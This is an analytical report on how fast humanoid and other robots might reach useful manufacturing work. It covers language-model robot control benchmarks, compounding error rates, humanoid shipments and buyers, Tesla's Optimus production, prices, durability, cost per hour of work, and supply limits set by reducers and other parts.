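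Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into an index. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, then began to improve. Playground suspects that AI companies are now training their language models specifically for robots, because the newest models are better at robot tasks than expected from their coding ability. If so, some of what looks like transfer may come from practice on similar tasks.

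### Slow and expensive control

Language models are flexible but slow. In one test, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision. On a BMW production line where robots load parts, each cycle lasts 37 seconds, so Astra could make about two decisions per part. Putting pens in a pen holder took Astra four hours and cost $55. Williams adds that such a model is too large to run on a robot, which would still need a small local model in case the connection failed.

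Playground finds that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on the real robots of a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, counting the failed attempts. That would buy almost four hours of labour at the $30 an hour that Binder uses for a worker. The human demonstrations for RoboDojo's real-robot tasks last 36 seconds on average. If the hardest tasks would take a person about that long, the computing costs hundreds of times as much as the person's labour.

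Playground projects that if the pace since September continued for another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of these tasks, in three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but even the slower projection is a large improvement. In both projections, time and cost fall only because the system fails less often. Faster or cheaper models would reduce them further, and further reductions would be needed, since $12 still pays for 24 minutes of a worker's time.

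This reverses part of the February assessment, in which Rivière and Denain judged that transfer held robots back more than speed did. For robots controlled by a language model, transfer has improved a great deal, and speed and cost are now at least as serious a problem. The assessment's ratings have held up better. The case for raising the rating for small-object insertion is stronger, but a perfect score in a simulator does not show that a real robot can do the task, and none of these tests shows cable work or furniture assembly in commercial use.

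Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports a sixfold rise in the success rate of Figure's robots at household chores, one month into a programme that pays people to film themselves doing housework. Since no success rate can exceed 100 percent, the earlier rate must have been below 17 percent, but the new one could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

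### How small errors add up

Most of these tests involve short tasks, and building a robot is a long one. If a job has n steps, the robot gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the job, the chance of finishing is

pⁿ

when errors are independent of each other. At 99 percent per step, a robot finishes a 50-step job without error about 60 percent of the time. At 95 percent, it finishes a 20-step job only about 36 percent of the time. A success rate that sounds excellent for one movement can therefore be useless for a whole assembly.

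The real figures may be worse, because one error often makes later ones more likely. A bracket that sits a millimetre out of place makes every later screw harder to fit. RoboDojo's long simulated tasks show this effect. The best model in July scored 26 out of 100 for partial progress but finished only 15 percent of its attempts.

Recovery works in the other direction. Suppose that the robot notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The chance of getting past each step rises to

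p + (1 − p)r

and the chance of finishing the job changes as follows:

| Share of errors repaired | 50 steps at 99% | 20 steps at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
| Half | 78% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 90% |

A robot that repairs most of its mistakes can thus outperform one that makes fewer but repairs none. In the 20-step job, repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 99.5 percent. To build nine in ten machines correctly when each takes 1,000 steps to assemble, a robot could leave at most about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. It could achieve this by succeeding at 99 percent of steps and repairing 99 percent of its errors.

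Repairs take time, and some errors can't be repaired. A robot that folds a towel badly can shake it out and start again. In a 24-hour run without human help, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4 percent success rate. But stripping a thread or cracking a circuit board ruins the part, and in a half-built machine the robot may have to remove other parts to replace it. So r is likely to be lower in assembly than in laundry.

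A robot also has to notice an error before it can repair it, and a slow language model can help with this without controlling every movement. In one test, a language model checked the actions a robot model proposed before the robot moved, which raised the success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 percent with no new training. Anthropic got more mixed results with a similar setup. Its newer models were better at recognizing actions that would fail, and the strongest helped with tasks the robot model could not do alone. But overall, the pair still did slightly worse than the robot model by itself, because the language model sometimes interfered with actions that would have worked.

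A person can repair the errors that the robot can't. In the 20-step job with a 95 percent success rate per step, the robot makes one error on average. If it repairs nine in ten errors, it needs help about once in ten jobs.

### From the mine to the finished robot

Machines working without an operator can do more of the early stages of making a robot than the later ones. Thousands of driverless trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu work in mines with little human oversight. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck with nobody in the loader, as part of a commercial job. The loader's maker, Actor, uses one of Physical Intelligence's models. In factories and warehouses, wheeled robots already carry loads of up to 400 kilograms. These jobs consist mainly of moving things, and an error of a few centimetres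 seldom matters.

Making the parts is also well advanced, as FANUC's factories show, and robots are starting to do varied finishing work too. Almond builds a two-armed robot, Axol, and wants it to build itself eventually. After four days of work with Physical Intelligence's models, Axol could remove the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. This is a step towards robots making robots, but it is only one operation on one of Axol's simplest parts.

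Robots have been shown to do much less of final assembly on their own. CATL's humanoids can plug in a flexible cable where there is room to work, but a humanoid's own wiring has to pass through narrow limbs and across moving joints, so installing it is more like wiring the inside of a PC case. Fitting the reducers and bearings requires close alignment. Every model in RoboDojo's charger task failed at that kind of alignment in July, though GPT-6.2 Astra has since managed it with a simpler part in simulation.

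New factories also require construction work, but none of Epoch AI's 14 tasks comes from the building trades. Construction companies use specialized robots for single steps such as demolition, surveying and laying bricks. People still do most of the work between those steps, on sites that change daily.

Repair is also missing from the list, although every factory needs it. A technician who clears a jam has to find the cause, remove parts that somebody else fitted and put them back in the right order. The closest of RoboDojo's real-robot tasks is taking apart LEGO bricks, and in July the best model succeeded once in ten attempts.

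## What the humanoids built from 2024 to 2026 show

A robot that could make such repairs would also have to run long enough to earn back its price, and a factory would have to build thousands of equally good copies. Until recently, too few humanoids existed to judge either point. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 in 2025 and that yearly output had been doubling every six months since 2022, which implies about 4,000 in 2024.

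Growth has stayed close to that pace. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Makers shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

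Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a third estimate of nearly 25,000. The estimates may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. Counterpoint, for example, counts Galbot as a humanoid maker, though one of the Chinese company's new industrial models is a pair of arms on wheels. By all these estimates, output is growing several-fold a year.

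Such growth from a tiny base is a poor guide to later years. Denain and Rivière calculate that continuing the trend would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they call this highly speculative because few of today's buyers want the robots for productive work.

### Who buys humanoids, and for what

More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, research or producing training data, according to Counterpoint. About 19 percent went to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, a total of about 4,000 robots in six months. By comparison, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024.

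Other firms sort the uses differently. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts performance, education, data collection and guided tours at over 85 percent of deployments. Another count, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent. The two counts may not conflict, since a robot that greets shoppers or performs for a fee could count as commercial.

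Most of the third quarter's growth in humanoid shipments came from parks, shops and public venues rather than factories, according to Counterpoint data reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). AGIBOT, the largest maker, may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026. UBTECH's shipments rose from about 1,000 in the first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter. UBTECH is known for selling to car and electronics factories, but INFOX.ru links the increase to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors.

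Most of these buyers do not need a robot that can do a manual worker's job. A robot in a show has to walk, dance and wave, but may not need working hands. A university buys a robot to find out what it can do, so even a failed experiment is useful. Companies that record training data often buy robots because the robots cannot yet do the task, and pay people to steer them through it.

Chinese customers account for more than 85 percent of demand, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Puresource News reports that Chinese orders in 2025 came to over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), mostly from state-owned companies for power plants, data centres and entertainment venues. China's ruling party has made humanoids a goal of its five-year plan, so a state-owned company may have reasons to buy one even if it does not save money. The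 government warned in 2025 of a possible bubble.

The sales are still evidence that makers can produce motors, legs and balance software by the thousand. A company that rents out dancing robots would soon lose customers if the robots kept falling over. But the sales are weak evidence about how well the hands work, and weaker still about whether a robot can work a shift every day for years. Li (2026) similarly argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that makers can already build humanoids at scale, but now have to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that scale.

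In January, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027. Their share was 18 percent in the first half of 2026, so it would have to quadruple in about a year.

### Tesla's attempt to mass-produce Optimus

A small dancing robot is much easier to build than a full-size humanoid with dexterous hands. Tesla is trying to mass-produce the full-size kind and should be unusually well placed to succeed. Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus* points out that Tesla's car and energy businesses already make many of the parts a humanoid needs, including motors, battery packs and power electronics.

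Tesla's early targets for its Optimus robot were far too high. The company had built a few dozen in 2024. That June, chief executive Elon Musk promised that one or two thousand would be working in Tesla's factories in 2025, and the following January he raised the figure to about 10,000 built by the end of the year, according to Tangermann's *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (2026). By March 2025 the goal was down to 5,000, and Tesla later dropped it because of trouble with the hands, heise's *Optimus Bot* reports.

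By the end of May 2025, Tesla had parts for 1,200 robots and had finished nearly 1,000, according to DIGITIMES. It then stopped production for a redesign. The joint motors overheated, the transmissions wore out too soon and the batteries ran down too fast. Quartz later put the year's output in the "hundreds". Outside estimates for 2025 range from a few hundred or fewer (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to the nearly 800 implied by Counterpoint's figures. By any of these counts, Tesla built at most a tenth of its January target.

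Tesla made a much larger commitment in 2026. It stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May, converted their assembly line in Fremont, California, to Optimus, and moved the cars' workers and engineers to the robot. Production rose about tenfold within months, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Citing that report, Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a continuous automated line that could build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000.

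Even 300 a week is a high rate for this industry. Over a year, it would equal the world's output of humanoids in 2025.

Building the robots reliably has proved harder. The hands break, parts do not line up during assembly, and suppliers cannot keep up quality at higher volume. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, and a machine with so many parts needs very good suppliers. If each part is sound with probability q, and faults are independent, the chance that a robot contains no faulty part is

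q^10,000

If one part in 10,000 were faulty, only 37 percent of robots would have no faulty parts, compared with 90 percent if one in 100,000 were. Inspection catches many faulty parts before assembly, and not every fault matters, but the calculation shows why a supplier that is good enough for a few dozen robots a week may not be good enough for thousands.

Tangermann reports that Tesla is also developing a "sensing glove" that someone could quickly replace, instead of relying on touch sensors built into the hand. This is a sensible way to deal with wear, because the surface that rubs against objects could become a cheap replacement part. It also means that Tesla was still changing a basic feature of the hand while the production line was already making hundreds of robots a week.

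Few of these robots do productive work. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks under supervision in closely controlled areas, and learning a basic task can take days. The version Tesla intends to sell has to meet stricter standards for durability and reliability than the current model, V3.

Tesla's own account is more positive. Its third-quarter report, published on 21 October 2026, announced that the first production-quality robots had come off the high-volume line. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes Tesla as saying it had shown that its current process was suitable for a commercial product, although it would keep changing both the hardware and the process. 易 notes that the report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue.

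Both accounts could be accurate, since a production line can build robots to specification even if the specification doesn't meet customers' needs. Musk told investors that parts of the design were still changing to make the robots safe, reliable and long-lasting. Executives said most of the electrical and mechanical design was stabilizing, but the hand was still the hardest part because of its custom gears, structure and long-term reliability. Optimus therefore does not meet level 8 on the Defense Department's manufacturing scale, which requires a stable detailed design.

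That makes the Fremont line a gamble. Unlike the manufacturers in GAO's study, Tesla has not waited. It has installed most of a line meant to build a million robots a year, and is preparing another in Texas for 10 million, while the hand's design is still unsettled. Tesla may have to replace expensive tooling if the hand changes a great deal, but it will have saved a year or more if the changes are slight.

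Musk expects the Fremont line to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach its full rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Going from 300 a week to 20,000 takes about six doublings, or one every two months if Tesla does it in a year. Musk expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the wait to hands, durability and AI. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said Tesla would be making a useful Optimus at scale near the end of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*).

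Until then, Tesla will be its own main customer. It plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data. At 300 a week, building 10,000 would take about eight months. Tesla could therefore make many robots in 2027 without any outside customer deciding that they are worth buying.

### Robots that customers already use for work

Some Chinese makers have got further with outside customers. Galbot supplies robots to pharmacies in a joint project with the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and by the third quarter of 2026 the project had moved from a trial to regular operation. AGIBOT has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car parts maker Joyson. UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for the industrial Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

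The pharmacies are the best of these examples, because the robots there serve real customers in regular operation. But the setting is easy, because the packages are small and sit on known shelves. AGIBOT's factory lines are closer to the work an industrial explosion would need, but Counterpoint describes the arrangements as partnerships, so the customers may be sharing the cost of an experiment. INFOX.ru reports that, according to Ethan Qi of Counterpoint, humanoids in industry, warehouses and logistics are still mostly in trials. Counterpoint expects wider use there in the first half of 2027.

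Counterpoint gives neither working hours nor output for any of these sites, so it is impossible to calculate what their work costs. At the 99 percent reliability CATL claims for its humanoids, a robot that plugged in one connector every ten seconds would fail three or four times an hour, and someone or something would have to notice and correct each failure.

Figures for both hours and output are available for DYNA Robotics' napkin-folding run, which averaged one napkin every 102 seconds over 24 hours. That is impressive for a robot, but a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and joints that last a day may still fail within a month.

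A repeat order would be better evidence than a launch. A factory manager who has used 20 robots for a year knows how often they stop, what they break and how many people it takes to keep them running. If that manager then bought 200 more at full price, without a subsidy, the robots would probably be saving money.

### Prices with and without capable hands

The cheapest humanoids now cost less than many laptops. The table gives prices from China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), converted at the newspaper's exchange rate, and Binder's figure for the Unitree G1.

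| Robot | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | Consumer | $1,500 |
| Unitree R1 | Entry-level | From $4,000 |
| Booster K1 | Entry-level | From $4,400 |
| Astribot T1 | Industrial | From $13,300 |
| Unitree G1 | Child-sized | About $13,500 |
| Leju Kuavo | Used for research and data collection | $45,400 on average in 2025 |

Humanoid prices have fallen fast. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 593,000 yuan in 2023, 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, a fall of 72 percent. Larger volumes and cheaper Chinese parts explain some of the drop, and Unitree also makes more than 90 percent of its core components itself. But an average also falls when customers switch to smaller models, and Unitree's best seller is now the smaller G1. The average price of a single series, Leju's Kuavo, is probably a better measure, and it fell by nearly 26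 percent in 2025.

Binder's growth model requires robots that can do industrial tasks, but makers design cheap ones like the Bumi for conversation and movement. A robot's starting price may also exclude a capable hand, which can cost more than the rest of the robot. The Wuji hands in Pei's survey cost about $16,000 each, so a pair costs about $32,000, more than twice the price of a G1 and more than Binder's entire $30,000 robot.

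The lowest figures for full-size machines are targets and forecasts. Tesla has reportedly aimed for $20,000. Sacra reports that Apptronik, an American maker, wants to cut the cost of parts for its Apollo humanoid to below $50,000, excluding assembly and development. The consultancy Roland Berger (2026) projects $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced humanoid, three times the price of an entry-level one.

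Sales revenue gives an indirect check on prices. Smart Analytics Global expects makers to ship almost 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and earn about $1.6 billion, or roughly $27,000 per robot. That average includes many small machines. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts manufacturing at 17 percent of revenue in 2025, more than its 13 percent share of shipments in early 2026. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that factories pay more than average for their humanoids. A $30,000 humanoid is possible, since companies already sell some for less, but we don't yet know whether a robot at that price can have hands that do a worker's job for years.

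### How long a humanoid lasts

Far less public information is available about humanoids' working life than about their price. The most specific field evidence for a full-size humanoid is the list of faults that stopped Optimus production in 2025. The list includes worn transmissions, but not how many hours they had run.

A rough estimate is possible from industrial arms. If a robot stops whenever any of its k joints fails, and the joints fail independently at the same constant rate, then

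MTBF of the robot = MTBF of one joint ÷ k

A typical industrial arm has six joints, so a humanoid with 30 joints of the same quality would break down five times as often. The arms in the car plant's paint shop had an MTBF of about 5,300 to 21,000 hours, so the humanoid's would be about 1,100 to 4,200 hours. If it worked around the clock, it would need a repair every six weeks to six months.

This is probably optimistic, because it leaves out wear in the hands, whose small gears and tendons wear faster than an arm's joints, and damage from falls, which a bolted-down arm never has. But a robot can keep working after a joint breaks if a technician can replace the joint in ten minutes. A humanoid with a low MTBF could last for years if its parts were cheap and easy to change. Tesla's glove is attractive for the same reason.

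The battery also limits working time. A robot that works for three hours, a typical battery life, and then charges for one is available for 18 hours a day. Even at full human speed, it would replace about three employees rather than the four Binder assumes. Swapping batteries would avoid the wait, but batteries also wear out. If one lasts for 1,000 charges of three hours each (again an illustrative figure), a robot that works for 20,000 hours will need seven.

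### The cost of an hour's work

Price, durability and speed combine into one number, the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = P ÷ (L × s)

A robot's cost per hour of human work is P/(L × s), where P is its price, L is its life in working hours and s is its speed relative to a person. A $30,000 robot that works at 0.3 of human speed for 2,000 hours does 600 hours' worth of human work, at $50 an hour. If it worked at human speed and lasted 20,000 hours, it would cost $1.50 an hour.

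The table applies the formula to a $30,000 robot. The lives and speeds are illustrative, not measurements of any real machine.

| Working life | 0.1 of human speed | 0.3 of human speed | Full human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | $150 | $50 | $15 |
| 5,000 hours | $60 | $20 | $6 |
| 20,000 hours | $15 | $5 | $1.50 |

The cost varies a hundredfold across the table although the price stays the same. A buyer who knows only that a humanoid costs $30,000 therefore knows little about whether it is cheaper than a worker. At Binder's wage of $30 an hour, a robot bought at the Kuavo's average price has to do about 1,500 hours of human work to pay for itself. At 0.3 times human speed, that takes 5,000 hours of operation.

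Roland Berger's projection of about $2 an hour is near the bottom of this range. To reach that figure, even if the robot's price were the only cost, a $20,000 to $30,000 machine would have to do 10,000 to 15,000 hours' worth of human work. It would have to work at close to human speed and have a working life comparable to the 16,000 hours that makers of industrial arms set as a minimum.

The price is not the only cost, however. Somebody has to help when a robot gets stuck, and Tesla's factory robots still work under supervision. If one attendant with a wage of W looks after n robots, the formula becomes

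(P/L + W/n) ÷ s

A $30,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours and works at 30% of human speed would cost $5 for each hour's worth of human work it does. If one attendant, paid $30 an hour, looked after every ten robots, that would add $10. With one attendant for every three robots, the total would rise to $38, which is more than the wage the robot is meant to save. Once a robot is fairly durable, halving how often it needs help can therefore save more than halving its price.

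Electricity, computing and repairs cost extra. Computing costs little if a small model runs on the robot, but at the prices Playground measured for language models, it would cost more than any other item here.

The cost of replacing worn-out hands needs a separate calculation, because hands wear with each grasp more than with each hour. A slow robot makes fewer grasps in an hour but needs as many to finish the job, so slowness does not add to this cost. At the price and rated life of the Wuji hand, each grasp costs 5.3 cents. If a person doing the job makes 360 grasps an hour with each hand, a robot's pair of hands adds $38 to the cost of the work that person does in an hour.

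A hand that lasted ten times as long, or cost a tenth as much, would bring this below $4. Simple grippers avoid most of the problem in jobs they can do well enough, so robots with grippers may well become cheaper than workers some years before humanoids with human-like hands do.

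## Whether parts and factories could multiply a design that worked

Even if engineers solved the problem of the hands and a humanoid could do most manual jobs for years, the first few thousand would be expensive and far too few to change the economy. How quickly the price fell and the number of robots rose would depend on factories and the supply of parts.

### How cost falls as production grows

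Benjamin Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a humanoid that costs about $100,000 and an industry that makes perhaps 10,000 a year. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, then applies an experience curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles. If b is that percentage, written as a fraction, the cost after n doublings is

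C = C₀ × (1 − b)ⁿ

Solar energy became about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling. A thousandfold increase in robot production, to 10 million a year, is ten doublings, so at the same rate

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $11,000

Todd rounds this to $10,000, about what a car costs to make. Estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent per doubling, and over ten doublings the differences compound:

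| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 10% | $34,900 |
| 14% | $22,100 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

At the lowest rate, a robot would still cost twice Binder's $30,000 when factories were making 10 million a year.

Humanoids are too new to show reliably how their prices fall as output grows. The average price of Leju's Kuavo fell by nearly 26 percent in 2025, while world output of humanoids roughly quadrupled. That works out to a price drop of about 14 percent for each doubling of output, but this covers only one product over one year, and Leju's own output may have grown at a different rate.

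Prices can also fall faster than costs. Laifual, a Chinese maker of strain wave gears, almost tripled its revenue between 2023 and 2025 by selling more gears at lower prices, according to the financial news site Finet. It also lost about 170 million yuan ($25 million) in each of those years. Research or financing may explain part of the losses, but the company may still have to raise its prices later.

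Todd thinks robots could eventually cost $1,000 to $2,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car. This step is weaker than the first, since a precision gear costs far more than the steel in it.

The running costs also depend on durability. A $10,000 robot that worked nonstop for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd doubles this to cover maintenance, adds 3 cents for electricity, and expects the cost of computing to fall from perhaps $10 an hour to almost nothing within six years. Three years of nonstop work is about 26,000 hours, well above the 16,000 that makers of industrial arms set as a minimum. The maintenance allowance is a third of the robot's price per year, about three times what Todd assumes for a car, but the robot would run constantly while most cars are parked for most of the day.

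### A billion robots from car factories

Like Shulman, Todd converts cars into robots by weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 50 percent allows for losses in the conversion. Todd rounds the result up to a billion and thinks the industry might reach that figure in under five years, citing the same wartime precedent as Shulman.

Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year. Without the car factories, Todd expects the increase to take much longer. Tesla has had many years in which its car production more than doubled, and at one doubling a year the increase would take 17 years. At 30 percent a year, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. The five-year figure therefore depends on how much of the car industry can make robots.

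One reader of Todd's post replied that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A carmaker depends on several layers of suppliers, and a shortage at any of them can stop production. The reader also expected each robot to need long testing and calibration, and thought scaling up would take 20 years. The point about suppliers is better than the rest, some of which is too pessimistic. The reader compares humanoids to chip-making equipment that costs $3 million, but companies already ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, some for under $2,000.

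Carmakers' suppliers can do part of the work of mass-producing robots. Zhang Guibing, who runs the robotics unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery, estimates that about 70 percent of automotive capabilities transfer to robots (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*, in the state-run Global Times). EYOU, a Shanghai company that makes robot joints, adopted the car industry's quality system, and one of its suppliers forges both car parts and robot housings. EYOU sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and expects to ship over a million in 2026. At 30 joints per robot, a million would be enough for about 33,000 humanoids.

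The capabilities that do not transfer may limit how fast production can grow. At a forum of component makers reported in *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (张, 2026), one executive said that some robot parts have no mature equivalent on the market, so robot makers have to develop them. Another said that motors only 6 or 8 millimetres across put new demands on materials. Schaeffler, a German supplier, has begun to stamp a reducer part that most of the industry still makes by machining, which is slow. Its China head said that a single joint still takes dozens of bolts to assemble. For a robot with 30 joints and 30 bolts in each, a worker or a machine has to fasten 900 bolts.

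Tesla converted its Fremont line from cars to robots within months, but the supplier quality problems that Lambert describes suggest that scaling up parts production is harder than converting a building.

### What Epoch AI's study expects by 2030

Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots could suddenly do most manual work and demand for them surged. They first look at products for which a war caused a similar surge. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after the surge.

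| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× |

None of these industries came close to the tenfold yearly growth that Todd's estimate requires. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the surge raised the yearly growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

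Their scenario has demand surge at the end of 2027. By then, they assume, the industry makes 200,000 humanoids a year and its doubling time has slowed to nine months, which means growth of 2.52 times a year. Three years of faster growth would give

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

or, in their rounder figures, 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

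The final estimate is lower, because output cannot rise much above the trend until new factories open. If money were not a constraint, a Chinese factory would take six to nine months to build. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, although American companies have refitted existing car plants in six to ten months. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla began building its Optimus factory in Texas at the end of March 2026, and that nearly six months later most of the steel frame was up and builders were pouring the concrete floors.

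Much of 2028 would therefore go into building factories, which leaves about two years of growth at full speed. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck with reducers, and probably simple hands. The lowest range is cautious, since output would reach 3.2 million a year by the same date if it only kept doubling every nine months, with no surge in demand.

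A shortage of workers would not limit production. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building those factories would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

The study leaves out two things that might speed this up. It assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and it does not count robots that help build robots, which it predicts will matter only after the first few waves of production. The AI-directed human labour in Forethought's first stage could help sooner, because AI could advise the people who build the factories before any capable robots were made.

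### The part that runs out first

A robot needs all its parts, so the scarcest one limits production:

robots per year = the smallest value of (yearly supply of a part ÷ number of that part per robot)

Denain and Rivière worked this out for each major component of a humanoid. Two kinds of reducer set the limit:

3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots

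That is about 30 times the output of humanoids in 2025, but it assumes that no other machine gets any of these reducers. The supplies of torque sensors and precise encoders would each be enough for 1.25 million robots a year, and the supply of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful enough that they would not limit production at any volume in the study.

Making more of one part does not help if another is equally scarce. 纽氏达特, a Chinese company that makes planetary reducers, is raising money for a plant that would make 1.5 million a year, half of Denain and Rivière's estimate of current world output. The plant would raise the limit set by planetary reducers to 750,000 robots, but the overall limit would stay at 500,000 until somebody also made more cycloidal reducers.

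Reducer makers can expand because their work needs micrometre rather than nanometre precision and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow fourfold by 2030 on current plans, and 10- to 30-fold if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. So far humanoids have put little pressure on suppliers. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese market for strain wave gears will grow by about a quarter in 2026, a year in which humanoid shipments may more than triple.

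The supply of strain wave gears may be smaller than the study assumes. Denain and Rivière estimate it at about 12 million a year, enough for a million humanoids with 12 each. But the Japanese company Harmonic Drive has capacity for only 3.47 million in 2026, according to broker research summarized in 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026). A new plant at its Chinese rival Leaderdrive will add 1 million, and Laifual will have capacity for 800,000 after expanding. These add up to 5.3 million, not counting Leaderdrive's existing plants or smaller makers. If the world total were 6 million, strain wave gears would be as scarce as the other two types.

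Worn-out robots would also compete with new ones for parts. Laifual's gears last more than 10,000 hours, Finet reports, which is a little over a year of nonstop work. If robots needed new gears at 10,000 hours, a million of them working around the clock would use up

1,000,000 × 12 × 8,760 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10.5 million gears a year

Replacing worn gears would use nearly the whole supply in Denain and Rivière's estimate, before anybody builds another robot. The gears may last much longer than the stated minimum, but a limit calculated only from new robots is too high for a large fleet that works hard.

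Raw materials matter more at Todd's scale than at Epoch AI's. IIoT World estimates that each humanoid needs about 3.5 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, whose export China controls. Ten million robots would need 35,000 tonnes of magnets, and a billion would need 3.5 million tonnes, roughly ten times what the world makes in a year. Converting car factories to build robots would not supply these magnets.

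### How a new hand moves the limit

These limits all apply to the one design in Denain and Rivière's parts list, a fairly basic humanoid with 22 reducers and without very dexterous hands. They note that Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and that reducer demand could triple or more if other makers copied it. Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* gives only 25 for each hand and forearm, or 50 for the pair. The lower count fits the tripling better, since 22 + 50 = 72, or just over three times 22.

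Suppose that every finger actuator needed a reducer, and that it came from the existing supply of one type. The limit on yearly production would be:

| Extra actuators per robot | With strain wave gears | With planetary reducers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 194,000 | 54,000 |
| 100 | 107,000 | 28,000 |

With 50 planetary reducers in the hands, the world could supply only about as many humanoids as makers are likely to ship in 2026.

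The table simplifies a good deal. Finger reducers are much smaller than those for other joints, so existing production lines may not be able to make them. If new lines made them, they would not reduce the supply of reducers for knees and elbows. Tesla's patents also describe linear actuators, which push and pull, so miniature screws might run short before gears did.

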